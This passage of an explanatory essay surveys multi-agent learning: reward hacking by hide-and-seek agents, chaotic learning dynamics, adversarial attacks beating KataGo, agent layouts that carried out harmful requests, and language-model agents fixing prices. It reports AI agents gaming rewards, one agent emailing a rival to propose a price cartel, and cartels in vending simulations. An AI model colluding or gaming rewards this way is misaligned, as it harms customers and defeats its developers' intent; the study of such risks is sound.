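The other three are harder to classify because the score measured the right thing. A seeker that rides a box into a fort does see the hiders. Surfing was therefore useful to the designers if they wanted good hide-and-seek in this simulated world. If they wanted skills that would make sense in the physical world, surfing earned reward but was useless to them, which fits Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking. Baker and colleagues evidently wanted the latter, since they list surfing among the "unwanted behaviors" that better environments should prevent.

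In a variant of the game, three hiders had to protect 50 food pellets from two seekers. The hiders learned to trap the seekers, which also surprised the researchers, who had expected them to build a large fort around the food. Two hiders used the preparation phase to push the immobile seekers into a corner. The third followed at a distance, waited until they had finished, then quickly fetched a long box to wall the seekers in without blocking its partners' way out. The hiders also learned to use two long boxes so that the seekers could not escape.

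This strategy kept the food safe without relying on a fault in the physics, so it resembles AlphaGo's Move 37 more than the upturned Lego block, except that these agents won by disabling their opponents before play began. A designer who cared about the seekers would have called it a serious failure. The strategy also required at least two hiders with different jobs, so it is the experiment's best example of a group achieving a high score in a way nobody had foreseen.

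### Whether a lone agent would have found the exploits

Baker and colleagues compared hide-and-seek with two methods that use something like curiosity to make a lone agent explore. The simpler method gives the agent a reward of 0.1/√N the Nth time it reaches a situation. The reward falls from 0.1 the first time to 0.01 the hundredth, so the agent keeps looking for new situations. The other method rewards the agent for reaching situations that a second network cannot yet predict well.

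The result depended on what counted as a new situation. When only the positions of the boxes counted, the agent moved around a lot and pushed boxes everywhere. When the researchers also counted the boxes' rotation and speed, or everything that a hide-and-seek agent could observe, the agent moved the boxes much less, because there were so many new situations that it could find them without doing anything interesting. The second method did slightly better with the full set of observations. Neither method produced anything like a shelter, and OpenAI describes the agents as moving objects about "in a seemingly undirected fashion".

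This comparison is informative about tool use but much less about exploits. The researchers measured how far agents and boxes moved, so a curious agent that rode a box across the arena would have shown up only as movement. They also removed the ramps when training curious agents for four of their five later tests, which left those agents with no obvious way onto a box.

A curious agent has no reason to prefer surfing to any other new movement, but a reward can supply one without a second learner. Suppose the researchers had taken hiders that already knew how to lock the ramps, stopped their training, and trained one seeker against them. The seeker would then face an ordinary single-agent problem in which surfing is rewarded. Lone agents have found many exploits that earned reward, from the Lego block to the deleted code that Gui's models searched for, so a lone seeker could probably learn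 to surf too.

Training against gradually stronger opponents may still have mattered, because an untrained seeker facing a finished fort, with the ramps locked away, would see no hiders and might never discover by chance the full sequence of moves needed to get inside.

The researchers also tested whether the agents had learned general skills by retraining them on five single-agent tasks and comparing them with curious agents and agents trained from scratch. The hide-and-seek agents did somewhat better on three tasks: locking a box and returning to the start, locking four boxes in an order they had to discover, and placing boxes on marked sites. They did slightly worse than the curious agents at remembering how many boxes had disappeared behind a wall to each side. At building a shelter around a cylinder, they ended up no better than the agents trained from scratch and took slightly longer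 to reach that level.

That last result is surprising because these agents had built shelters in millions of games. Agents from the first stage had never used a tool, yet they did about as well on the two building tasks as agents from later stages. Baker and colleagues suspect that the skills were too entangled with the rest of the game for the agents to reuse them. If so, the exploits were probably just as tied to the arena.

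### Capture the Flag, Dota 2 and football

A year before the hide-and-seek paper, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues trained a population of 30 agents to play Capture the Flag in the video game Quake III Arena (*Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, 2018). The agents saw only the screen and the points, could not send messages, and kept changing partners. Winning was too rare a signal to learn from, so each agent also had an internal reward for events such as picking up a flag. The training procedure replaced weak agents with altered copies of strong ones. Halfway through training, agents often followed a teammate around, but they later mostly stopped, and towards the end they defended their home base more. Pairs of agents captured on average 16 more flags per game than pairs of humans, and agents also cooperated with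 human partners they had never met. The internal rewards were proxies that agents could hack, but an agent that collected them without helping its team to win would tend to be replaced. This safeguard works when winning is what the designer wants and is easy to measure.

*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, a system that played Dota 2, a game between two teams of five heroes. Five copies of one network each controlled one hero. The network played 80% of its training games against its current self and 20% against past versions, to avoid forgetting how to beat older strategies. The researchers adjusted how much the heroes shared their rewards with a number τ, which they called team spirit. If a hero earns ρ and the team's average is ρ̄, the hero receives (1 − τ)ρ + τρ̄. For example, if one hero earns 1 and the other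 four earn nothing, the first hero keeps everything when τ = 0. When τ = 0.5 it gets 0.6 and each of the others gets 0.1, and when τ = 1 all five get 0.2. Low values worked better early on, when each hero still had to learn the basics. At one stage all five heroes moved around in a single group and fought whoever they met, which worked in the short term but gave up the resources elsewhere on the map. Later they concentrated resources on their strongest heroes, as human teams do. The system beat the world champions 2–0 in April 2019 and then won 99.4% of 7,257 public games, with 29 teams winning the other 42 between them. Its teamwork was less purely emergent than the hiders', because it was rewarded for gold, kills and buildings as well as for winning.

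Liu, Lever and colleagues (2021), in *From Motor Control to Team Play in Simulated Humanoid Football*, taught simulated humanoids to play two against two. The players first learned to move by imitating recordings of people, then practised drills such as dribbling and shooting, and then played full matches. Both players on a team earned a reward for a goal. They also earned smaller rewards for moving towards the ball and for sending it towards the goal. These did not directly encourage teamwork, and if anything they encouraged both players to chase the ball, which is what the players did at first. Over weeks of training, the shared reward for goals came to outweigh the habits that the smaller rewards had taught, and the players went from chasing the ball individually to dividing the pitch between them and passing. Liu and colleagues tracked this change by measuring how often exactly one member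 of a team was within two metres of the ball, how often the players passed, and how well the receiver had positioned itself.

### Teams of language models

Developers now also use self-play with language-model agents. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists security training that pits attackers against defenders, as well as debates and negotiations between agents. These agents start with a language and a good deal of strategic knowledge, so they can coordinate from the first move, though it is less clear that they coordinate well.

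Artiles, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *TextCraft*, tested this in a strategy game that models play entirely through text. Each player gathers resources, builds an army and tries to destroy the enemy's command centres, and sees only the part of the map near its own units. In the team version, two models play against two, each with its own army and its own view. The researchers pitted pairs of models that could send each other messages against identical pairs that could not, with 24 games for each pairing:

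| Pair of models | Won with chat | Lost with chat | Drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash | 12 | 12 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 8 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 | 6 | 18 | 0 |

The benefit to the middle pair is doubtful, because a gap as wide as 15 to 8 would occur by chance about one time in five. The harm to the strongest models is better supported, since a gap as wide as 6 to 18 would occur by chance only about one time in 44.

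The weakest pair suffered from false reports. Haiku said 25 times that its barracks was ready, and 21 of these claims were untrue. The strongest pair made no such mistakes in the 33 claims that the researchers checked, but it suffered because the two models agreed on a bad plan. In 15 of their 24 games they endorsed saving for extra command centres, and they completed only one. Early in 22 of the 24 games, they had produced a smaller army than their silent opponents.

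To test this explanation, Artiles and colleagues replayed three games on a map where the pair had lost all eight. Whenever one model proposed the expansion, they edited its partner's reply into an objection and left the rest of the message unchanged. After 16 such edits across the three games, the pair won all three. It kept up with its opponents in producing soldiers and used the chat to aim at the same targets. Three games is a small sample, but the change from no wins in eight games to three in three is hard to attribute to chance. Either model might have dropped the plan on its own, but the plan hurt the pair once both had endorsed it.

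The researchers also looked for exploits in a separate tournament of 900 one-against-one games among 18 models. They audited the 270 games of the three strongest models and ran automatic checks on the rest, and found no broken rules and no win that relied on a fault in the game. The contrast with hide-and-seek offers limited reassurance, because these models had not trained on the game and each played only 100 tournament games. The seekers learned to surf after 380 million games in which every success made the winning moves more likely.

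Another of their experiments was closer to training. A stronger model read a weaker model's games against simple scripted opponents and wrote it a handbook of up to eight tips. Haiku had lost all ten of its tournament games against Sonnet, but it won 55% of their games once it had the handbook. With a handbook that the stronger model wrote from the rules alone, it won none. The choice of practice opponent also mattered. GPT-5.6 Luna won 79% of its games against a panel of eight language models after practising only against a program that built soldiers, but 29% after practising only against one that built a different unit. *Alpha-Kitten* (2026) reports a similar effect in a card game. Agents that trained more often against fixed outsiders became the best at beating outsiders, including two language models, but were among the worst at beating other trained agents.

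Language models can also coordinate without talking, to a limited extent. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) had copies of the same model play one-round games in which each copy was told that the others were copies. With two players, many models did better than the equilibrium strategy would have, especially when success required matching actions. In team games with three possible actions, most did worse.

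### What competition adds to the search for exploits

A lone agent that has found a reliable way to score has little reason to look for another. The seekers had a reliable method using ramps, but the hiders blocked it within about 10 million games. The seekers then went about 270 million games without a good response before they found a flaw that the designers had missed. Competition therefore keeps agents searching for exploits long after a single agent would have stopped, and directs them toward whatever the other side has not yet blocked.

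Opposing teams also counter some exploits themselves. The hiders stopped the seekers from surfing by locking the boxes, without any change to the simulator, but they could do this only because the rules let them lock boxes. The seekers had no way to stop a hider from running off the map, so the researchers had to add a penalty for leaving it.

The faults in the physics and the gap in the score existed before the agents competed, and a single agent could exploit each of them. Box surfing was worth learning only against an opponent, but it did not require a teammate. A tester could have revealed it by placing a single trained seeker in front of a fort with the ramps locked away, and a better simulator would have removed it. Judged by the three questions, box surfing is close to ordinary reward hacking.

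Trapping the seekers in a corner is a different case. Two hiders pushed while a third waited with a box, so a tester watching any one of them alone would have seen only pushing or fetching. The reward correctly measured the safety of the food, so it had no error to fix unless someone had thought beforehand to protect the seekers.

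## Whether a group of learning agents is harder to predict than one

Baker and colleagues did not expect the seekers to ride on boxes, but one wrong forecast proves little. Whether groups are harder to predict than single agents depends on what a developer wants to know. One question is where training will end, meaning which policies the agents will have once they stop changing, if they ever do. There is a substantial mathematical theory about this. Another is what the agents will do after training when they meet a new partner, a new opponent or a new division of labour, and most of the experiments on this are recent. A third is when a group will gain an ability it still lacks, and there is very little evidence about that.

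### Why each learner faces a moving target

In the corridor, an agent's best policy could change whenever the blocker learned something. Researchers call this the moving target problem, and according to *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), most results about single learners no longer hold because of it. *A Modular Perspective for Modeling MARL Systems* (Maisonhaute, Soulié and Michel, 2026) points out that a single agent's environment can also change during training. The agent may still learn in that case.

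A small calculation shows how much difference a second learner can make. Suppose first that a single learner chooses a number x to minimize the loss x²/2. The slope of this loss is x, so each step of gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 replaces x with x − 0.1x = 0.9x. The error shrinks by a tenth at each step, and after 100 steps less than 0.003% of it is left.

Now suppose there are two learners, one choosing x and the other y. The first wants the product xy to be as small as possible and the second wants it to be as large as possible. The equilibrium is x = y = 0. The slope of xy is y for the first learner and x for the second, so if they update at the same moment with the same step size,

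x_new = x − 0.1y and y_new = y + 0.1x.

From x = 1 and y = 0 they move to (1, 0.1), then to (0.99, 0.2), and so on around the equilibrium. Squaring both equations and adding them gives

x_new² + y_new² = 1.01 × (x² + y²).

Their distance from the equilibrium therefore grows by about half a percent at each step, and after 100 steps it is 1.64 times what it was. Gidel, Berard and colleagues (2018) derive this result for any step size in *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks*. A smaller step slows the spiral but never reverses it. The single learner can also overshoot if its step size is above 2, but a smaller step always prevents this. The single learner has one loss that goes down as it learns, whereas the two learners have no quantity that both are reducing.

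Small changes to the procedure can determine whether the learners approach the equilibrium. If they take turns, they circle it at a bounded distance and never reach it. If each learner first calculates where both would be after one ordinary step, then uses the slopes at that point to make its actual move, they spiral inward, and their distance from the equilibrium falls to about 61% of its starting value in 100 steps. Gidel and colleagues wanted such methods for training image generators, in which one network produces pictures and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones.

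The outward spiral is easy to predict, because the formula gives the distance after any number of steps. Learning that fails to settle is hard to forecast only when small uncertainties about the starting point grow into large ones, as they do in chaos.

### Chaos in simple and complicated games

*Chaos in learning a simple two-person game* (Sato, Akiyama and Farmer, 2002) reports chaos in a model of rock-paper-scissors where two players gradually shift towards the moves that have worked well for them. The frequency of a move grows at a rate equal to that frequency multiplied by the amount by which the move's payoff exceeds the player's average. When a tie is worth nothing, the frequencies cycle regularly.

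Sato and colleagues then made every tie worth ε to one player and −ε to the other, which keeps the game zero-sum. They reported results for five starting points. Between neighboring points, the only difference was a shift of one percentage point between paper and scissors in the first player's choices. With ε at 0.25, three of the five led to chaos and two to regular motion. With ε at 0.5, four led to chaos. In the most chaotic case at 0.25, a small error in the starting point doubles about every 14 units of the model's time, so measuring the start a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about 140 units. Regular and chaotic starting points also lie so close together that nobody can say in advance whether an arbitrary start will lead to regular motion or chaos.

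However, each player's average payoff over time equals the equilibrium payoff, so an observer can predict it without following the play.

Sato and colleagues suspect that clever learners make a group harder to predict. If one player's strategy changes in a regular way, an opponent who can extrapolate will exploit it, so they conjecture that sufficiently sophisticated learners end up either at an equilibrium or in chaos. Groups of people did neither in *Cyclic Game Dynamics Driven by Iterated Reasoning* (Frey and Goldstone, 2013). They played a relative of rock-paper-scissors that rewards thinking exactly one step ahead of the others, and they fell into stable cycles. The players managed only about two steps of such reasoning, so the result doesn't refute the conjecture, but it shows that a group can be far from equilibrium and still behave regularly.

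Rock-paper-scissors might be a special case, so Galla and Farmer (2011), in *Complex dynamics in learning complicated games*, generated two-player games at random, with 50 moves for each player. Whether the players' strategies settled depended largely on how closely one player's gain matched the other's loss, and on how quickly the players forgot old results compared with how strongly they favoured successful moves. Strategies tended to settle when the game was close to zero-sum and memories were short, and usually kept changing when the payoffs were unrelated and memories were long. In the most complicated cases, a move could dominate for a while and later have a probability as low as 10⁻⁷². Payoffs went through quiet periods broken by bursts of large swings, much as prices do in financial markets.

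These results also support the other side of the argument. Galla and Farmer mapped the conditions under which learning settles, and anyone who can place a new game on that map can predict whether to expect chaos, though not which moves the players will later make. Their model simplifies learning by assuming that players adjust their strategies slowly compared with how often they play, and that they learn what every move would have earned, including the moves they did not make.

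Sanders, Farmer and Galla (2018) found in *The prevalence of chaotic dynamics in games with many players* that the range of conditions in which learning settles shrinks towards zero as the number of players grows. This finding is the most direct support for the view that large groups are hard to predict. But each player's payoff in their random games depends on every other player's actions, while an agent in a large real system may deal with only a few others.

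Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved a much more general result. For almost any process that changes smoothly within a bounded region, and any chosen level of precision and length of time, there is a table of payoffs that makes the learners' strategies follow the process that closely for that long. As an example, they built a game with 11 moves in which learning reproduces the Lorenz system, the standard illustration of the "butterfly effect". Throughout, the learners' average payoff approaches what the best fixed strategy in hindsight would have earned, so a developer who watched only average performance would see nothing unusual.

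*No-Regret Learning in Games is Turing Complete* (2022) extends the result by showing that such learning can simulate a universal computer, so no general method can tell, for every game, whether learning will ever reach a given state. These are worst cases, since the researchers chose the payoffs to produce the behaviour, and imitating a complicated process may require an enormous payoff table. They also assumed that learning is continuous and that both players start with the same strategy. A single learner could face similar limits if its environment were complicated enough to contain a computer. The theorems leave open whether the games that agents actually play are hard to forecast.

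### Which games settle, and at which equilibrium

Agents do settle in some kinds of game. If they all share one reward, each agent's uphill step raises the same quantity, and they generally come to rest if the steps are small enough. Agents with opposed interests can settle too. Suppose the product game adds a penalty of x²/2 for the first learner and y²/2 for the second, giving each its own reason to stay near zero. With the same step size of 0.1 and both updating together, the distance from equilibrium now shrinks by about 9% per step, almost as fast as for the single learner. Games with this kind of pull towards the equilibrium are called strongly monotone, and ordinary gradient learning converges in them.

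How fast agents learn can also affect whether they are predictable. In an example from *Heterogeneity, reinforcement learning, and chaos in population games*, a population with two types of agents settles when both learn slowly and becomes unstable or chaotic when they learn faster. *Memory loss can prevent chaos in games dynamics* considers a congestion game, in which agents choose between two resources, such as two roads. The behavior of fast learners with perfect memory inevitably becomes chaotic, but forgetting can make it predictable.

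| Kind of game | What learning does |
|---|---|
| All agents share one reward | Generally settles with small steps, though perhaps at a poor equilibrium |
| Opposed interests, with a pull towards equilibrium | Settles with small steps |
| Opposed interests, as in the product xy | Spirals outward, circles or settles, depending on how the learners update |
| Random games with many moves, nearly zero-sum, short memory | Usually settles |
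| Random games with many moves, unrelated payoffs, long memory | Usually cycles or becomes chaotic |
| Two roads, perfect memory | Becomes chaotic if learning is fast enough |

Even when learning is sure to settle, a game may have several equilibria, and predicting which one the agents will reach is called the equilibrium selection problem. In the stag hunt, suppose both hunters start by choosing the stag with probability 0.6 and then shift towards whichever animal pays better. The stag pays 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 1 = 2.8 on average and the hare pays 3, so both shift towards the hare, which lowers the stag's payoff further until they hunt only hares. If they start at 0.7, the stag pays 3.1 and they end up hunting stags. The outcome therefore depends on where the hunters start as well as on the payoffs. In the random games that Sanders and colleagues studied, cooperative games also tended to have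 many possible resting points, while competitive ones tended to produce cycles or chaos.

Training a single network from different starting points can also produce different results. This hardly matters if each resulting network does its job. It matters more for agents that must work together, because two conventions that each work well can be incompatible, like driving on the right in the United States and on the left in India.

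A large group can be easier to predict than its members. If 10,000 agents each choose between two roads at random, nobody can predict which road a given agent will take, but the number on each road will be within 100 of 5,000 about 95% of the time. This works only if the agents choose independently, which copies of one language model do not do when they have read the same message.

### Strong Go programs that lose to weak players

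In a two-player zero-sum game, an idealised form of self-play provably leads to an equilibrium, where no opponent can gain an advantage. Go should therefore be a favourable case for predicting how a trained agent will fare against an unfamiliar opponent. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested this on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an opponent against a frozen copy of KataGo and let it query KataGo's network while choosing its moves. Training the opponent took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo set to search deeply enough to be superhuman.

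The opponent plays badly and loses to human amateurs. It lures KataGo into forming a large ring of stones, then captures the ring because KataGo does not detect the danger. KataGo still lost 72% of the time when it examined ten million positions per move. Human experts can learn the trick and use it without a computer. *Adversarial policies in Go* lists several other programs with the same weakness, including Leela Zero and FineArt.

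*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three fixes. The first trained KataGo on positions from the attack. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker, but after further training the attacker won 92% of the time. The second alternated nine rounds of attack and defence. A new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used to train the defended program, then beat it in 81% of games at a moderate search depth. The third used a different kind of neural network, and the ring attack beat that too. By elimination, the researchers suspect self-play itself, because an opponent that is equally strong and thinks the same way gives a program little reason to explore strange positions.

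The evidence that self-play caused KataGo's weakness is only circumstantial, and image classifiers, which have no opponents in training, also fail on specially constructed inputs. A tester could find the weakness by training an attacker against KataGo alone, so finding it hardly requires a group of learning agents. The Go results do show that a program's performance in millions of games against copies of itself is a poor guide to how it will play against an unfamiliar opponent.

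### The same agents in a different arrangement

Language-model agents can behave differently when a developer changes only how they are organised. In *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) gave harmful requests to systems built on OpenAI's GPT-4o and compared 13 arrangements of agents. The arrangements differed in which agent did what, which agents could communicate, and what each could remember. The agents worked in a web browser, wrote code or operated a desktop computer. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each system carried out in full.

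| Arrangement | Browser | Code | Desktop |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 10.0 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| Star: a coordinator instructs four specialists | 31.0 | 17.5 | 9.1 |
| Chain: each specialist passes its work to the next | 16.0 | 42.5 | 15.9 |
| Mesh: four specialists communicate directly | 7.0 | 20.6 | 13.6 |

The star was the riskiest of these layouts in the browser, but the least risky way to organise a group in the other two environments. The desktop figures come from only 44 requests, so 4.5% and 9.1% represent two and four requests. The differences in the browser and in coding are too large to be explained by a few requests. Ordinary testing on harmless tasks would not have revealed the risk in the browser, because a star with two specialists did slightly better than the single agent on those tasks while carrying out 38% of the harmful requests.

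Hagag and colleagues offer a plausible explanation for the difference between the layouts. A specialist in a star sees only a fragment of the task, such as an instruction to click a button, while each agent in a mesh sees the whole goal and can refuse. If so, letting agents see one another's work through shared memory should also improve safety. They tested this with a star and a mesh in each environment, and shared memory consistently improved safety in only one of the six combinations. The explanation therefore does not predict the effect of shared memory, even though it fits the results for the layouts.

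The model matters at least as much as the arrangement. GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, carried out at most 3% of the harmful browser requests in any arrangement and none of the coding ones. Qwen3-VL went from 9% as a single agent to 40% with two specialists. Better safety training therefore removed most of the unpredictability, although even strong models became more vulnerable in desktop tasks when one agent simply delegated work to another.

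Changing the model can also change how a group works when nobody is trying to misuse it. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment that asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and the group shared a forum and a code repository. The study tested five Claude models and gave each group 12 hours. It measured coordination by how much of the proposed code the group merged into the shared version and how much agents worked on files that others had mostly written.

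Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 worked on the same files, but their changes often conflicted and many were abandoned. In groups of 80, the Sonnet 4.6 agents proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 agents proposed 980, and both groups completed few. Agents running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview merged most of their work, mainly because each agent kept to its own files. Only the Sonnet 5 agents both shared files and merged most of their changes, but the games were bad with every model.

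The researchers also tried assigning roles and appointing one agent as chief executive, but neither made much difference. This is a problem for developers, who can rewrite a prompt in minutes but may have to rely on a model that another company trained. A developer who had learned to manage the conflicts of Opus 4.6 would have faced a different problem with Opus 4.8. The experiment covered one kind of project and one company's models, so it is weak evidence about how other groups would change.

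### Riedl's test for structure beyond the members

It would help to know whether a group has any structure that an observer would miss by studying its members one at a time. Riedl looked for such structure in the number-guessing game. Let V be some state of the whole group and X₁ to Xₙ the states of its members. Write I(A; B) for the mutual information between A and B, meaning the number of bits by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. The group's score is

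S = I(V now; V next) − [I(X₁ now; V next) + … + I(Xₙ now; V next)].

A positive score means that the group's present state predicts its next state better than all the members' separate contributions added together.

Suppose two agents each show a red or a blue light in every round. Each light on its own looks like a series of coin tosses, but the two either always match or always differ. Knowing whether they match now therefore gives one bit of information about whether they will match next, while knowing the colour of either light alone gives none. The score is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1.

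If ten agents all show the same colour and never change it, the group's colour gives one bit about its future, but so does each agent's, so the score is 1 − 10 = −9. A negative score can arise simply because the members duplicate one another, and it can hide real structure. Riedl therefore also looked at pairs and triples of agents, and compared every score with scores from shuffled data, in which the agents' guesses no longer lined up.

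In the guessing game, V was the amount by which the group's total missed the target. Tested individually, only about 3.5% of the 600 groups passed a 5% significance test, no more than chance would produce. The evidence comes from pooling the groups, whose scores were above zero overall. In groups whose agents were told to think about what the others might do, the guesses of three agents together also helped predict the group's next error, but no better than the best two of the three did. The structure that mattered therefore seems to have been fairly simple. Groups with these instructions did not succeed significantly more often than the rest.

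In Riedl's results, the groups with the clearest coordination were also the steadiest, and their next error was easier to predict than that of groups whose agents hardly adapted to one another. Coordination therefore does not always make a group harder to predict. An observer who watched only individual agents, rather than the whole group, could have missed this.

### When a new ability will appear

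Single agents can also change suddenly during training, as in the abrupt drops in true reward that Skalse and colleagues describe. Competition makes prediction harder, because an agent may have no use for a skill until its opponents change. For example, the seekers had no use for riding on boxes while ramps still worked.

The abilities of a group of language models may follow partly from skills measurable in one model. When Riedl repeated the guessing game with other models, three did about as well as GPT-4.1, but the small Llama 3.1 8B largely failed. Riedl attributes the failure to its weaker ability to reason about what others are thinking. If that is right, testing this skill in a single model would give some warning of when groups will start to coordinate.

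General ability is a less reliable guide to how a group will behave. In the software project, agents running Sonnet 5 could share files without constant conflicts, but agents running Mythos Preview could not. Anthropic also asked groups of four agents to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also held private facts that together favoured the right one. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time, whichever model it ran. Groups running most of the models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, while groups running Mythos 5 did so about 85% of the time. Nobody could have predicted from the single-agent scores which model's groups would succeed first.

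## Agents with separate goals that collude or fight

Baker and colleagues wanted their hiders to work together, and Anthropic wanted the same of the groups of agents it asked to choose between job candidates. When agents serve different owners, people may want them to compete instead. For example, if two shops' pricing agents agree to stop competing, customers lose the benefit of that competition. Agents with different owners can also fight over something they both need, which harms their owners.

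### What counts as collusion

Collusion is cooperation between agents whose job is to compete, check one another or work in isolation. A single message can contain both collusion and legitimate cooperation. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026), a study of emails between agents that run simulated vending businesses, reproduces such a message from Claude Opus 4.6 to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Writing as "Charlie Downs", the Claude agent offered to share its supplier contacts and proposed that the operators all charge $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. Sharing supplier contacts costs customers nothing and might lower prices, but the price agreement would cost them money. The agent stated its aim openly in its own reasoning, listing "contacting George about pricing" among its next tasks.

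That email is an attempt at explicit collusion. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (2025) defines explicit, or overt, collusion as sellers stating their intent and agreeing to cooperate. In tacit collusion, sellers make no agreement, but each watches what the others charge and learns that it earns more by not undercutting them.

Tacit collusion leaves no messages to find, so researchers look for it in prices. *Shall We Team Up* (2024) uses two benchmarks: the Bertrand equilibrium price, which two sellers settle on when they compete on price, and the cartel price, which they would charge if they were one firm. Sellers count as colluding if their prices stay close together and between these benchmarks for 200 rounds. Equal prices alone don't show collusion, because competing sellers also end up charging the same price.

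In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) also require that the sellers' joint profit exceed what they would earn under competition, and that no seller could gain by deviating, given how the others would respond. This excludes sellers who charge a high price only because they have not thought of undercutting.

### The repeated pricing game

Suppose n sellers offer the same product. Customers buy from the cheapest, and sellers who tie share the customers equally. At the price that maximizes their combined profit, the sellers earn 300 per round in total, or 300/n each. A seller who undercuts the rest by a penny takes almost the whole 300 for one round. The others then sell at cost in every later round, so nobody earns a profit.

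Let δ be the discount factor, the present value of 1 earned in the next round. Keeping the price up is worth

300/n × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = 300 / (n(1 − δ)),

and undercutting is worth 300. Keeping the price up is therefore at least as good when n(1 − δ) ≤ 1, or

δ ≥ 1 − 1/n.

With a discount factor of 0.8, the sums come out as follows:

| Sellers | Profit per round for each | Value of keeping the price up | Value of undercutting once | Lowest δ that sustains the price |
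|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 500 | 300 | 0.667 |
| 5 | 60 | 300 | 300 | 0.8 |
| 8 | 37.5 | 187.5 | 300 | 0.875 |

Three sellers can sustain the high price but eight cannot, because each of the eight has a smaller share to lose and just as much to gain by cheating. This result fits Drexler's view that collusion is easier when few systems need to take part.

The calculation assumes the other sellers notice the lower price at once. If they take one round longer, the cheating seller earns 300 + 0.8 × 300 = 540, which is more than 500, so the agreement among three sellers fails too. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) lists four things a cartel must do: agree on its terms, monitor its members, punish violators, and keep outsiders from expanding their supply. Software makes monitoring easy. It also shortens the rounds, which raises the discount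 factor. An owner who values next year's money at 10% less than today's has a discount factor of 0.9 per year, but about 0.9997 per day. If agents reset their prices daily, the condition can hold with more than 3,000 sellers. A real cartel of that size would fail for other reasons, such as competition from a newcomer who never joined it.

Meeting the condition makes collusion possible but not certain. Selling at cost remains an equilibrium at every discount factor, and the condition can't be used to predict which equilibrium the sellers will reach. It also applies only if nobody knows when the game will end. If everyone knows which round is the last, no later punishment can deter a seller from undercutting in that round. Sellers then have no reason to hold back in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

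### Pricing experiments

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano et al., 2020) reports that fairly simple reinforcement-learning programs could learn to collude. The programs repeatedly set prices in a simulated market and could not communicate. Without being programmed to do either, they learned to charge more than the competitive price and to punish price cuts. When one program cut its price, the others responded with a temporary price war, then gradually raised their prices again.

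Language models can collude without training in the market. In *"Guinea Pig Trials" Utilizing GPT* (2023), two sellers running OpenAI's GPT-4 competed for more than 800 rounds without communicating. The competitive price was 6 and the cartel price was 8. The sellers explored the whole range between those prices, tried undercutting each other a few times, and settled at around 7. Repeated runs gave similar results.

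Anthropic ran a larger version of this game in August 2026, with between three and eight Claude agents. Each agent paid the same wholesale price of 10 and tried to maximise its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent wrote to the rest that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to help divide up the market. By the third round, the agents had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. When they had no direct channel, they matched one another's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

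The evidence for explicit collusion is strong, since the agents wrote their agreement down. The evidence for tacit collusion is thinner because Anthropic does not report the price at which the agents matched one another. Matching at 15 would have been collusion, while at 10.01 the agents would have been competing about as hard as they could. The board made collusion easier because it let every seller spot an undercutter immediately.

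Huang and colleagues tried three sellers with a cost of 10 over ten rounds. The sellers could send one another short messages that committed them to nothing, and no prompt mentioned coordination or raising prices together. A run counted as collusion if prices trended upwards or if the lowest price stayed at 15 or more. The researchers ran each of three prompts five times:

| Prompt | Runs with collusion |
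|---|---|
| Rules of the market and the goal of maximum total profit | 1 of 5 |
| The same, plus advice to value long-term returns | 0 of 5 |
| The same, plus a patient, reward-seeking personality | 3 of 5 |

Huang and colleagues suspect that the personality made the difference, but that is hard to establish with five runs per prompt. If three colluding runs fell at random among the ten runs with the last two prompts, all three would land in the group with the personality about one time in 12. Their test also uses only prices, so it does not check their second condition, that the sellers deter one another from undercutting. Still, collusion among language models is not inevitable, since 11 of the 15 runs had none by this measure.

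### Cartels in Vending-Bench Arena

Andon Labs, a company that tests how AI agents run businesses, has seen cartels form over much longer periods. In its Vending-Bench Arena, several models each manage a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year and can email one another. The notes titled *Andon Labs*, which cover Anthropic's testing of Claude Mythos Preview, quote a prompt that threatened the less profitable agents with shutdown.

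Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel to fix prices in the Arena. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less than its predecessors. Claude Fable 5 then reversed this decline. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion in a contest with Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

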